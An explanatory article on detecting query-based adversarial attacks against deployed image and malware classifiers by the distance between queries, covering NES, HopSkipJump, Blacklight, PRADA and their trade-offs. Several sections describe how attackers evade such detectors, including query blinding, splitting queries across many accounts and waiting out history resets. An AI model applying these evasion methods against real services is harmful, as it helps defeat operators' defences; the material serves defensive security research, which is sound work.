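# Detecting query-based adversarial attacks by the L_p distance between queries

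## Query-based attacks and why their queries resemble each other

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "dog" or "skier" for a photograph, or "benign" or "malware" for a program file. Many companies keep their classifiers on their own servers, where users can send inputs (queries) and receive answers but can't see the inside of the model. Someone who can send enough queries can still learn from the answers how to alter an input until the classifier gets it wrong. This is called a query-based attack. It usually takes thousands of queries, most of them nearly identical to one another, so a defence can store past queries, measure how far each new one is from them, and flag those that are too close.

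### The attacker, the defender and the budget

Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) uses a definition from earlier work, in which an adversarial example lies within a distance ε of some natural input x, called the source, but the classifier gives the two inputs different labels. A small enough ε, or perturbation budget, keeps the true class fixed, so any change of label is a mistake. Without this limit the problem would be trivial, because an attacker could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat, and the classifier would be right to change its label.

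In *Blacklight*, by Li, Shan and colleagues, the attacker starts from x₀ and sends queries x₁, …, xₙ to a classifier F. The attack succeeds when F(xₙ) = t and ‖xₙ − x₀‖ₚ < ε, where t is a class chosen in advance. This is a targeted attack; an untargeted one accepts any wrong class. *Blacklight* puts n between a thousand and a million. It assumes that the attacker cannot see the model's weights but has ample computing power and several accounts, and switches to a new account whenever the operator closes one. The defender sees every query from every account but has finite storage, so it must clear the record of past queries periodically, for instance every day or two.

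For images with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a common limit on the change to any one pixel is 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Li and colleagues chose this limit after finding that many query-based attacks failed at 0.03, the usual limit for attackers who have the model's weights.

Malware needs a constraint other than the bound ε. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) represents a program as a vector of zeros and ones, each recording whether the program has some feature, such as a call to a particular system function. The attacker may change any number of features as long as the program still does its harm.

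### Four ways to measure distance

Take two inputs x and y with d positions each. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has d = 3,072, because each pixel carries three colour values. The distances in common use are:

- L0 = the number of positions i at which xᵢ ≠ yᵢ
- L1 = Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|
- L2 = √( Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² ), or in its normalised form √( (1/d) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² )
- L∞ = the largest |xᵢ − yᵢ| at any single position

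L1 and L2 are given by the formula (Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) with p = 1 and p = 2, and L∞ is its limit as p grows. L0 counts the positions where two inputs differ. It is usually grouped with the others, but it is not a norm, because doubling every difference would double a norm but leaves this count unchanged. L0 is still a proper distance, since it is zero only for identical inputs, is symmetric, and obeys the triangle inequality. On binary vectors it is the Hamming distance.

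The measured size of a change depends heavily on the choice of distance. Adding 0.01 to every value of the 32 × 32 image gives an L0 of 3,072, an L2 of about 0.55, and an L∞ and normalised L2 of 0.01. Changing a single value by 0.5 gives an L0 of 1 and an L2 and L∞ of 0.5. The two changes are nearly the same size under L2, but L0 and L∞ rank them in opposite orders. On binary vectors, much of this variety disappears because every changed value differs by exactly 1. L1 then equals L0, and L2 is the square root of L0. L∞ is 1 after any change, which is one reason Rashid and Such measure malware queries with L0.

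### Scores and labels

How much an attacker learns from each query depends on what the server returns. A score-based attack uses the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the classes, so a fall from 0.91 to 0.90 shows that a change went in a useful direction. A decision-based attack has only the label, which stays the same until the input crosses the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the classifier's answer changes. Most small alterations therefore appear to do nothing.

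Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how many more queries an attack needs when the classifier returns less information. They ran targeted attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.05 on a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The median attack took 11,550 queries with all the scores available, 49,624 with only the top class and its score, and about 2.7 million with only the top label. Label-only attacks have since come to need far fewer queries, but Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, still describe them as needing large numbers of highly similar queries, often up to tens of thousands.

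### Starting at the source and moving outward

The attack by Ilyas and colleagues goes by the name of the method it borrows, natural evolution strategies (NES). In the version that sees all the scores, the search begins at the source image. The attacker needs the gradient, meaning the direction of change that raises the score of the target class fastest. Anyone with the weights could compute it directly. Testing each colour value separately would cost 536,406 queries for one gradient of a 299 × 299 image. NES alters all the values at once along a random direction u, asks for the score on either side, and averages over n such directions:

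g = (1 / 2nσ) Σ [ P(t | x + σuᵢ) − P(t | x − σuᵢ) ] uᵢ

Here P(t | x) is the score of the target class and σ sets the size of the alteration. Each direction has a positive weight in the sum if it raised the score and a negative weight if it lowered it. The attacker then moves each pixel value by a fixed amount according to the sign of g, brings any value more than ε from the source back within that limit, and repeats.

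The published settings keep the queries close together. With σ = 0.001, a query lies about 0.001 from the centre of its batch in normalised L2, a quarter of one step on the 255-step scale. Two queries on opposite sides of the centre are about 0.002 apart. The centre of the next batch differs by at most 0.01 at any pixel. The budget keeps every centre within 0.05 of the source, so no two centres can differ by more than 0.1 at any pixel, however long the search runs.

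Raising σ spreads the queries out but makes them less useful to the attacker. The formula estimates the slope of the score averaged over a cloud of points around x, and the wider the cloud, the worse this approximates the slope at x itself. Some widening is possible, however. In the label-only version, the attacker replaces the missing score with the share of points in a small neighbourhood that the model labels as the target class. Chen, Carlini and Wagner found that this version still worked reasonably often when they widened the neighbourhood's radius from 0.001 to 0.064. The queries therefore tend strongly to be close together, but the attack does not mathematically require one fixed distance.

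The same substitution explains the 2.7 million queries. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 points for each gradient and 50 labels in place of the score at each point, so a single step took at least 2,500 queries, all near one image.

### Starting at the target class and moving back

Most label-only attacks, including the label-only NES attack, start from an input that already has the wrong label rather than from the source. They then reduce the input's distance from the source while keeping that label. Starting at the source wouldn't help because every small change there returns the same label, so the attacker learns nothing from it.

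*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which is the simplest case. An untargeted attack starts from random noise, and a targeted one starts from any image of the target class. Each round proposes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the source image constant, followed by a small step towards the source. If the label is still wrong, the attacker keeps the new point; otherwise the attacker tries again from the old one. Both steps are fractions of the remaining distance, so they shrink as the search approaches the source. The attack also adjusts its sideways steps so that about half of them keep the wrong label, and each discarded proposal adds another query near the same point. The queries can therefore start well apart but cluster together late in the attack.

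HopSkipJump (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, *HopSkipJumpAttack*, 2019) also uses information from the proposals that the Boundary Attack discards. Two of the three parts of each round produce near-duplicate queries by construction.

The round begins with a binary search along the line between the current misclassified point and the source. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the boundary, and repeats. With the paper's L2 setting and a 32 × 32 colour image, this takes about 18 halvings, so the final two queries differ by a few millionths of the original distance between the point and the source.

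Next comes the estimate of the gradient direction. The attacker queries at least a hundred points, all at the same small distance δ from the boundary point, and notes which side of the boundary each falls on. Averaging the directions, with a plus sign for one side and a minus sign for the other, gives an arrow that points roughly straight across the boundary. No two of these queries can be more than 2δ apart in L2. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that, at a point on the boundary, the cosine of the angle between the expected estimate and the true gradient is at least

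1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²)

where S measures how firmly the classifier gives the wrong label, ∇S is its gradient, and L limits how quickly that gradient can change from place to place. Doubling δ quadruples the possible error. The factor d² means that δ has to shrink in proportion to 1/d as inputs grow, and the paper sets it to the distance from the source divided by d: one part in 3,072 for the small image, one in 150,528 for an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels. The round ends with a longer step along the arrow, which the attacker halves until the label is wrong again.

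HopSkipJump was much more efficient than the Boundary Attack. After 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 photographs, its median untargeted example was at an L2 distance of 0.56 from its source, compared with 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. HopSkipJump is more efficient because the attacker learns more at each point, but this still requires sending queries close to that point. The HopSkipJump paper notes that a platform might treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud.

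Li and colleagues checked the pattern on ImageNet with eight attacks of both kinds. The average L2 distance between consecutive queries was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between ordinary images, measured on 2,000 random pairs. This comparison can overstate the gap, because real traffic is not always as varied as random pairs. Lee and colleagues give the example of stills from a surveillance camera, where innocent queries also resemble each other.

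### The stateful detector and its measures

A stateful detector stores past queries, or compact representations of them, and compares each new query with them. The simplest version flags a query whose distance to some stored query is below a threshold τ. Chen, Carlini and Wagner built the first stateful detector for adversarial examples, which uses the distances between a query and its nearest neighbours. Blacklight instead compares short sets of hashes.

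Four measures describe how well such a detector works. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate queries that it flags. Even a small rate matters at the scale of Facebook's content moderation, which Li and colleagues put at 300 million images a day, because a rate of 0.1% would mean 300,000 wrongly flagged images daily. The attack detection rate is the share of attacks in which the detector flags at least one query before the attack succeeds. Detection coverage is the share of an attack's queries that it flags. Work on malware also uses the evasion rate, the share of malware samples that end up with a benign label despite the defences. The evasion rate also depends on the classifier, since a robust one can keep it low even when the detector misses a lot.

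A detector can flag 100% of attacks without preventing any, because a single flagged query counts as a detection and the attacker needs only the answers to the other queries. Li and colleagues traced a 328-query attack on Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector in which the attacker changed accounts after each ban. The detector flagged and refused 6 queries, a coverage of 1.8%, but the server answered the other 322 and the attack succeeded.

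Chen, Carlini and Wagner's results show the same pattern. Every attack in their basic test eventually succeeded, although the detector flagged the Boundary Attack an average of 288 times in 14,720 queries and NES 6,377 times in 325,200, or about once every 51 queries for both. This rate fits a detector that compares each query with its 50 nearest neighbours and clears its history after every detection, so that 50 more queries must arrive before it can flag another. They did not consider this a failure, because each detection closes an account, and an attacker who needs hundreds of paid or verified accounts for one adversarial example may give up. That argument is weaker where accounts are cheap, and coverage then becomes the more important measure.

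### Attacks that leave no trail

Some attackers train a substitute model on the same task, use full access to its weights to compute an adversarial example, and send only the finished input to the target. This works because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. The target's query history then contains no earlier attempts for that input to resemble, so no choice of distance or threshold will detect the attack. Chen, Carlini and Wagner exclude these attacks by definition. Li and colleagues also exclude the variant in which the attacker first queries the target to label training data for the substitute.

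The detector misses adversarial examples computed on substitute models, and how much this matters depends on the attack. Brendel and colleagues cite success rates of up to 100% in certain scenarios for examples computed on several substitutes. Targeted examples transfer less reliably. Ilyas and colleagues cite a test against the commercial service Clarifai in which only 18% transferred. Chen, Carlini and Wagner propose combining their detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples computed on other models. That training is not effective against query-based attacks, so the detector is still needed for those.

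## Choosing the distance

A stateful detector flags a query that is close to a stored one, so the choice of distance determines which queries count as similar. The detector can use a different distance from the one that limits the attacker, because the perturbation budget limits only how far the final adversarial example is from the source, while the detector measures how far apart all the queries sent along the way are. For instance, Chen, Carlini and Wagner gave their attackers an L∞ budget but compared queries with a version of L2.

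### Two changes to the same image

Take a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and alter it in two ways. A uniform shift adds 0.01 to every value, which brightens the picture too slightly to notice. A spot change turns five values from 0 to 1 and leaves the other 3,067 alone. The distances between the original and each altered copy are:

| Distance | Uniform shift | Spot change | Closer to the original |
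|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 3,072 | 5 | Spot change |
| L1 | 30.72 | 5 | Spot change |
| L2 | 0.55 | 2.24 | Uniform shift |
| Normalised L2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | Uniform shift |
| L∞ | 0.01 | 1 | Uniform shift |

A detector with an L0 threshold of 10 would flag the spot change and miss the uniform shift. With an L2 threshold of 1, it would do the opposite.

Which of these errors matters depends on how the attack alters its queries. NES changes every value by a tiny amount, so two of its queries differ in almost all 3,072 positions when pixel values are unrounded. Two unrelated photographs do too, so an L0 count on raw values can't separate this attack from ordinary traffic. L2 and L∞ separate them easily. For an attack that repaints only a small patch, L0 gives the clearest signal, and L∞ is useless because changing a single value from 0 to 1 puts two images as far apart as L∞ allows.

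Papers also differ in whether L0 counts pixels or individual colour values. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) defines L0 on images as the number of modified pixels. Under that definition, the uniform shift has an L0 of 1,024 rather than 3,072, because each colour pixel has three values. A defender who borrows an L0 threshold from a paper has to check which definition it uses.

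### Binary feature vectors

Many malware classifiers use binary feature vectors. For two such vectors, the L0 distance, the L1 distance and the square of the L2 distance all equal the number of features that differ. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) describes this count, the Hamming distance, as a natural choice for binary features. L2 adds no information to it. For example, flagging pairs of queries with an L0 distance below 10 flags the same pairs as using an L2 threshold of √10, or about 3.16.

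On images, L0 and L2 disagree mainly about small changes, and the entries of a binary vector can't change by small amounts. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi illustrate this indirectly with two attacks on an undefended Android malware classifier, both with full access to its weights. Both attacks search among fractional values and then round the result to zeros and ones. With the better of two standard rounding rules, the attack that minimises L0 succeeded in 94.88% of cases and the one that minimises L2 in 49.45%. Many small changes can add up to a smaller L2 distance than a few large ones, but rounding removes the small ones.

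L∞ has a different problem. It doesn't show how many features changed. Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, consider L0 a good choice because it counts all the changes. In their tests on 500 features of Android apps, an attack that adds the most influential features one at a time changed 1.89 features on average, while an attack that uses a neural network to generate the altered vectors changed 227. L∞ is 1 in both cases.

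L0 and L2 are equivalent for single pairs of inputs but not for averages over several neighbours, which Chen and colleagues use in their detector. Suppose one query has two stored neighbours at L0 distances of 1 and 16, and another has two at 8 and 8. The L0 averages are 8.5 and 8, so the second query looks closer to the stored queries. The L2 averages are 2.5 and about 2.83, so the first query looks closer. Averaging L2 gives more weight to one very close match, which may suit a defender looking for near-duplicates.

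L0 and L2 also differ when the features are not binary. *Generation & Evaluation of Adversarial Examples for Malware Obfuscation* (2019) treats programs as sequences of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. Programs modified with L2 as the measure of closeness fooled the classifier more often than programs modified with L0. The choice between the two therefore matters for a detector that works on bytes, as it does for one that works on images.

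### Why raw L2 falls short on images

For images, L2 on the pixel values seems the obvious choice, and it works well as long as the attacker keeps every query within the perturbation budget. If two images with 3,072 values each are within an L∞ budget of 0.05 of the same source, they differ by at most 0.1 at each value, and so by at most 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54, in L2. Chen and colleagues tried a detector that used raw L2 with a threshold of 5.07, so only queries near opposite extremes of the budget could have avoided detection.

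But the attacker doesn't have to keep every query within the budget, because only the final adversarial example has to stay near the source. Chen and colleagues' main objection to raw L2 is therefore that an attacker can easily inflate it. Adding 0.05 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image hardly changes what the picture shows but moves it by 2.77 in L2. A slight rotation or sideways shift can also produce a large L2 distance, because the edges in the picture land on different pixels. An accurate classifier will usually give the altered picture the same label, so the attacker can randomly alter each query and still learn roughly what they would have learned from the unaltered one. Chen and colleagues call this query blinding.

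Their other objection is that raw L2 requires storing a full copy of every past image, which takes up space and means holding users' pictures for longer than necessary. Li and colleagues add that it is slow. They needed 23 minutes on a six-core server to compare one ImageNet query with a million stored images, and the time grows in proportion to the number stored.

### A learned distance

Chen and colleagues kept L2 but measured it between encoded images instead of between pixels. They trained a neural network, the similarity encoder, to turn each image into 256 numbers, which the detector stores and compares. At 16 bits per number, an encoded CIFAR-10 image takes up 512 bytes, compared with 3,072 for the original.

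The encoder should place two versions of one picture close together and different pictures far apart. Chen and colleagues began with a small network that already classified CIFAR-10 images with 76% accuracy, and replaced its last layer with a new one that has 256 outputs. They then trained the network on pairs of images. A positive pair consists of an image and an altered copy of it, and a negative pair consists of two different images. If eᵢ and eₚ are the encodings of a positive pair, and eⱼ and eₙ those of a negative pair, the training minimises

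‖eᵢ − eₚ‖² + max(0, m² − ‖eⱼ − eₙ‖²)

The left term falls as the positive pair moves together. The right term falls as the negative pair moves apart, until the distance between them reaches the margin m, which Chen and colleagues set to √10. To make the altered copies, they shifted, rotated or cropped the images, added one of two kinds of random noise, or changed the brightness, the contrast or the scale of the pixel values.

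To measure what the encoder contributed, they ran NES with query blinding against their detector and against a version that used L2 on raw pixels. At first each alteration moved an image by 2.32 in L2 on average, and the encoder made no difference. With random changes of brightness, for example, the encoder flagged an average of 264 queries per successful attack and raw L2 flagged 263. This is unsurprising, because alterations of that size are well below raw L2's threshold of 5.07. They then increased the average alteration to 5.10 and also tried an auto-encoder, a network that they trained to produce altered images that lie far apart in L2 but keep their label:

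| Alteration | Queries per successful attack | Flagged with the encoder | Flagged with raw L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 24,500 | 481 | 60 |
| Scale of pixel values | 25,700 | 504 | 88 |
| Contrast | 19,100 | 375 | 85 |
| Auto-encoder | 13,400 | 97 | 12 |

The encoder flagged four to eight times as many queries as raw L2 distance did. The comparison somewhat favors the encoder, because its training included changes of brightness, scale and contrast. It flagged about one query in 51 on these changes, the highest rate its design allows. The rate fell to one in 138 on the auto-encoder's alterations, which were not part of the encoder's training.

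The encoder must also stay secret, since an attacker with a copy could look for alterations that change the encoding but not the label. Using an encoder does little to shorten detection time, because the detector still has to search all the stored encodings. When Li and colleagues put a million CIFAR-10 queries into one shared history, each new query took about 12 seconds to check, while the classifier needed 50 milliseconds.

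A more basic difficulty is that legitimate users also send different versions of the same picture. Li and colleagues tested dhash, a perceptual hash, which is a short code designed to stay the same when someone resizes or retouches an image. Such codes are quick to look up, but dhash flagged over 10% of legitimate photographs from Flickr and 67% of legitimate video frames. A distance that stays small when someone slightly rotates a photograph of a dog will tend to be small between two different photographs of the same dog as well. Making the distance less sensitive to alterations makes it harder for an attacker to disguise queries, but it also causes more false matches between legitimate queries.

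### How Blacklight compares images

Blacklight is at the strict end of this trade-off, matching only images that are nearly identical. It reduces each query to a fingerprint of 50 hashes, so it doesn't have to calculate a distance to every stored image.

The detector first rounds the pixel values coarsely, a step known as quantisation. With values on a scale from 0 to 255, it calculates

Q(x) = ⌊ ((x + salt) mod 255) / q ⌋

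for each value x, where the brackets mean rounding down. The default q is 50, which sorts the values into six buckets, and most tiny changes leave a value in the same bucket. This rounding affects only the detector's copy, and the classifier still receives the original image.

The salt is a secret random number, different for each position in the image. Without it, an attacker could work out the boundaries between buckets and then change the fingerprint with very small alterations. Li and colleagues built an attack that does this. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded in 15% to 25% of runs without the salt, depending on the underlying search method, and in none with it. They also tested an attacker who knew the bucket width and the other settings but not the salt. This attacker avoided detection, but only by altering the queries so heavily that the answers were no longer useful, and no attack succeeded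 within 100,000 queries.

After rounding, the detector arranges the values in one row and slides a 20-value window along it, one position at a time. A CIFAR-10 image gives 3,072 − 20 + 1 = 3,053 overlapping windows, and each value, except those near the ends, appears in 20 of them. The detector then applies a cryptographic hash function to each window together with another secret salt. Identical windows always produce the same number, called a hash, but changing even one value in a window produces an unrelated hash.

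The detector keeps only the 50 largest hashes. Because the hashes are effectively random, this is like taking a random sample of the windows, except that identical images always yield the same sample. Nearly identical images therefore share most of their kept hashes, and an outsider can't predict which parts of an image the sample will cover. The resulting fingerprint takes 1.6 kilobytes, about half as much as a raw CIFAR-10 image and 1% as much as a 224 × 224 ImageNet image.

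To check a new query, the detector looks up the query's 50 hashes and counts how many each stored fingerprint shares. It flags the query if any fingerprint shares more than a threshold number of hashes, 25 by default.

The bucket width, q, and the window length also affect what counts as similar. In Li and colleagues' tests, detection coverage rose quickly as q went from 1 (no coarse rounding) to 50, then levelled off for most attacks. The false positive rate rose above 0.1% as q approached 100. Longer windows reduce both false positives and coverage, because a longer window is more likely to contain a value that differs. Li and colleagues used windows of 50 values for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on a black background, because many shorter windows would contain only background, which is the same in every image.

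### What the fingerprint measures

This comparison behaves like an L0 distance on the rounded image, except that it counts windows instead of single values. A window either matches or doesn't, so once a value has moved to another bucket, how far it moved makes no difference.

The mathematical analysis in an earlier version of the Blacklight paper supports this reading. There Li and colleagues treat the probability of flagging a pair of images as a function of D, the number of window hashes that differ out of a total of N. If a fingerprint holds S hashes and the detector requires more than T matches, this probability is at most

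Σ C(N − D, k) · C(D, S − k) / C(N, S), summed over k from T + 1 to the smaller of S and N − D

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The sum is the chance that a random sample of S windows contains more than T unchanged ones. The size of the change at each pixel does not appear in it.

The uniform shift of 0.01 shows how far hash matching can depart from L2 distance. It moves each value by 2.55 steps on the 255-step scale. The six buckets have six borders, including the one where the scale wraps around, so with a random salt each value has a 6 × 2.55 / 255 = 6% chance of changing bucket. A window of 20 values has a 0.94²⁰ = 29% chance of staying unchanged. On average, fewer than 15 of the 50 hashes match, so the detector will rarely flag the pair, although the L2 distance is only 0.55.

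If five scattered values change by half the scale, the L2 distance is 1.12, twice as large, but the change affects at most 100 of the 3,053 windows. About 48 hashes match, and the detector flags the pair. Blacklight therefore ranks the two changes in the same order as L0, not L2. The match with L0 is not exact, because the position of the changes also matters. Five adjacent values affect only 24 windows in total.

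The original spot change, from 0 to 1, doesn't change the fingerprint at all. On the detector's scale it runs from 0 to 255, and the formula puts both values in the same bucket because they leave the same remainder when divided by 255. This matters little for photographs, but if a defender scaled binary malware features to 0 and 255 and reused the formula, all inputs would get the same fingerprint.

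Queries from a real attack usually differ by much less than the uniform shift. Two NES queries on opposite sides of a batch's centre differ by an average of 0.4 steps per value. At that distance, by the same calculation, about 82% of the windows stay intact and about 41 hashes match, well above the threshold.

Rashid and Such nevertheless describe Blacklight as a detector that flags queries when the L2 distance between them is below a threshold, but the Blacklight paper does not support this. Li and colleagues motivate their design by showing that consecutive attack queries are much closer to each other in L2 distance than ordinary images are, and they use L2 to set the budget for some of the attacks they test. Their detection rule only counts shared hashes. Measuring the L2 distance between hashes would be pointless, because even a tiny change to a window produces an unrelated hash.

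Rashid and Such test a detector on malware as an example of this kind of defence. It uses L0 to count differing features, which suits binary vectors and is closer to Blacklight's method than their description suggests. But the detector has no windows, hashes or sampling, so its results do not show how well Blacklight itself would work on malware.

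## Building the check: history, comparison rule and response

An L_p distance compares two queries, but the check has to handle a stream of them. The defender must decide which past queries to compare each new one with, how to combine the distances, how long to store each query, and what to do when the check flags one.

### The basic algorithm

Stateful detectors differ in detail, but most follow the same steps, given a classifier F and a threshold τ:

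```
history ← empty
for each new query x:
    z ← represent(x)            # raw values, an encoding or a fingerprint
    s ← compare(z, history)     # small when x resembles past queries
    flagged ← (s < τ)
    add z to history; drop entries that have expired
    if flagged: carry out the chosen response
    otherwise:  return F(x)
```

For binary malware features, "represent" returns the feature vector and "compare" returns the smallest number of features by which that vector differs from any stored vector. Rashid and Such set τ to 10 for a detector of this kind. Blacklight counts shared hashes, so the inequality is reversed.

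The detector should compare each query with the history and then store it, in one uninterrupted step. If it stored the query first, every query would match itself at a distance of zero. If it stored the query only after the classifier had answered, near-duplicates that arrived at the same moment could all pass. The queries in a NES batch can easily arrive together because they don't depend on one another's answers.

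The pseudocode also stores the queries it flags, as Blacklight does. Suppose τ is 1 and an attacker sends queries along a straight line, each 0.6 beyond the last. A detector that stores every query flags all of them after the first. A detector that stores only the queries it passes flags the second query, passes the third because it is 1.2 from the first, and keeps alternating, so it answers half of the queries.

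Exact repeats need a separate rule. People often send the same file twice, and Li and colleagues removed pixel-identical images before they measured false positives. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, an attacker learns nothing from a repeat. The server can store an ordinary hash of each raw input and return the earlier result when the same hash appears again.

### Comparing with the closest past query

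The simplest comparison rule takes the minimum distance from a new query to any stored query. Rashid and Such's L0 detector works this way, and Blacklight in effect does too, because it needs only one matching fingerprint. A single near-duplicate triggers the rule, so it can flag an attack as early as its second query. To avoid detection, the attacker has to keep every query at least τ away from all stored queries.

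The drawback is that chance matches become more likely as the history grows. If two unrelated legitimate queries lie within τ of each other with probability p, a new legitimate query will match at least one of n stored queries with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is roughly np when np is small. With a million stored queries, a false positive rate of 0.1% requires p to be about one in a billion. The formula treats the pairs as independent, and real traffic contains clusters of similar pictures, so it is only a rough guide. But a threshold that works for a short history can clearly be too loose for a long one.

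### Averaging over the nearest fifty

Chen and colleagues use the mean distance to the k nearest stored queries, with k = 50. One close match has little effect on it. If a query has one neighbour at distance 0 and 49 at distance 10, the mean is 9.8, whereas if all 50 are at distance 1, it is 1. Uploading two or three versions of the same photograph therefore doesn't trigger the check, but the large clusters of queries that attacks produce do.

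An attack can evade this rule by keeping its clusters small, because the detector cannot flag anything until it has 50 stored queries to average over. Mixing in unrelated queries doesn't give the attacker the same advantage, because they are too far away to displace close neighbours from the nearest 50.

To choose k, Chen and colleagues calculated the threshold each value would allow at a fixed false positive rate of 0.1%. The threshold rose steeply up to about k = 50 and then levelled off. With a higher threshold, an attacker has to spread the queries further apart to avoid detection. Even the widest sampling radius that label-only NES could use raised the mean distance to the 50 nearest neighbours from 0.032 to 2.32 in raw L2, well below the threshold of 5.07. A k above 50 would have raised the threshold only slightly, while delaying the first possible detection and requiring more computation.

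### Testing the whole set of distances

PRADA checks how the distances between a client's queries are distributed, not whether any of them is small. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues introduced it in *PRADA* (2018) to detect model extraction, in which an attacker queries a model to train a copy of it. Researchers have since also tested it against query-based attacks.

The method relies on the fact that the distance between two random points in a bounded region, such as a cube, nearly follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Juuti and colleagues expected distances between ordinary queries to follow a similar distribution. An attacker who generates queries with a controlled step size repeatedly produces the same few distances, which appear as spikes in the distribution.

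For each new query x from a client, PRADA does the following:

1. It looks up the class c that the classifier gives to x, and measures the L2 distance from x to the nearest stored query of that class. It adds this distance to a set D.
2. It stores x only if the distance is above a limit for class c. The limit is the mean minus one standard deviation of the distances already recorded for that class's stored queries, and it never goes down.
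3. Once D holds more than 100 distances, it leaves out any that are more than three standard deviations from the mean and applies the Shapiro-Wilk test to the rest.

The Shapiro-Wilk test calculates

W = ( Σ aᵢ d₍ᵢ₎ )² / Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²

where d₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in increasing order, d̄ is their mean, and the constants aᵢ depend on where the values of a sorted normal sample would be expected to fall. W is close to 1 for normally distributed values and lower for others. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold, for which Rashid and Such use 0.9, following the original paper. Juuti and colleagues also tried two other tests of normality and chose this one because it gave the largest gap between ordinary clients and attackers.

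PRADA can detect regularly spaced queries even when they are far apart, which the other two rules would miss. However, irrelevant traffic can defeat it more easily. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can add dummy queries until the distances look normal again. The test also fails when an attack does not need artificially spaced queries. *D-ADD* (2025) concludes that PRADA is insensitive to attacks like KnockoffNets, which extracts a model by sending it ordinary images from another dataset. The paper's experiments used pictures of clothing to query a classifier for handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100 photographs to query a CIFAR-10 classifier. A minimum-distance rule would probably miss such attacks too, since the images are not near-duplicates.

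PRADA has other limitations as a defence against query-based attacks. It compares a query only with stored queries of the same class, so it never compares two near-duplicates on opposite sides of a decision boundary, where label-only attacks send many of their queries. It also tests a client's whole stream of queries, so an alarm doesn't identify the ones that the server should have refused. Because the first query in each class adds no distance to D, the earliest possible alarm comes at the 102nd query. In Li and colleagues' tests, the first alarm came after 111 to 115 queries on average.

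### One history per account or one for everyone

PRADA and the detector by Chen et al. keep a separate history for each account. This keeps the histories short and prevents one user's queries from causing false positives for another. But an attacker with several accounts can split an attack's queries among them, and the detector will never compare queries from different accounts.

Li and colleagues measured the effect with eight attacks on CIFAR-10, using the same account-switching attacker as in their 328-query example. Detection coverage was 1.0% to 2.1% for Chen and colleagues' detector and 0.8% to 0.9% for PRADA. Each attack succeeded exactly as often as it did with no defence, with success rates ranging from 85% to 100% across the attacks.

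An attacker can avoid detection altogether by splitting the queries among accounts so that none sends enough to trigger the rule. With k = 50, an account that sends only 50 queries is safe. HopSkipJump needed 1,205 queries on average in Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, so 25 accounts would be enough. Chen and colleagues estimated that their most effective attack would use up 97 accounts, but that attack took 13,400 queries. The cost of accounts therefore offers less protection as attacks need fewer queries.

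Blacklight and MalProtect, Rashid and Such's detector for malware, keep one history for all users. They compare each query with all the others, whoever sent it, so the number of accounts makes no difference. Pooling the histories doesn't work for every rule, however. Li and colleagues note that PRADA becomes much less accurate in a pooled history, since each new query barely changes the distribution. The k-nearest rule still works but has far more queries to search through. The minimum rule needs a stricter threshold, as the formula above shows.

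A shared history also lets users affect one another. Lee and colleagues tested their detector on noisy copies of a single image partly because an adversary might send many similar but harmless queries to overwhelm a similarity check. In a shared history, such queries could make the server refuse other people's pictures. A visible refusal is also a privacy risk, because a user can infer from it that somebody has recently sent something similar.

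### How long to keep past queries

Chen and colleagues clear an account's history after each detection. That makes sense if the account is about to close, but with a shared history it would let an attacker wipe the record at any time by triggering a flag.

Blacklight instead clears everything at regular intervals. Li and colleagues tested an attacker who stops after each refusal and resumes once the detector has reset. They ran each of five attacks 100 times on CIFAR-10. One of them, ECO, is a score-based attack that searches over a discrete set of changes instead of estimating a gradient. The averages for successful attacks, with the waiting time worked out for one reset a day, were:

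| Attack | Resets needed | Queries sent | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1,092 | 1,121 | 3 years |
| Boundary Attack | 2,285 | 6,160 | 6 years |
| NES with scores | 11,471 | 12,695 | 31 years |
| ECO | 16,590 | 16,591 | 45 years |
| NES with labels only | 65,837 | 67,099 | 180 years |

Except in the Boundary Attack, the attacker had to wait for a reset before nearly every query. Li and colleagues call the strategy highly impractical, which is fair for these attacks at this interval. But the time needed is the number of resets multiplied by the interval. With hourly resets, HopSkipJump would take about 45 days. An attack that needed 100 queries would finish within 100 days even with daily resets. A patient attacker could also work on many source images at once, since queries about different images don't match one another.

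A sliding window, which MalProtect uses, drops only the oldest query each time a new one arrives, so the detector never loses its whole history at once. A periodic reset deletes even a query that arrived just before it, whereas a sliding window keeps each query until newer ones fill the window.

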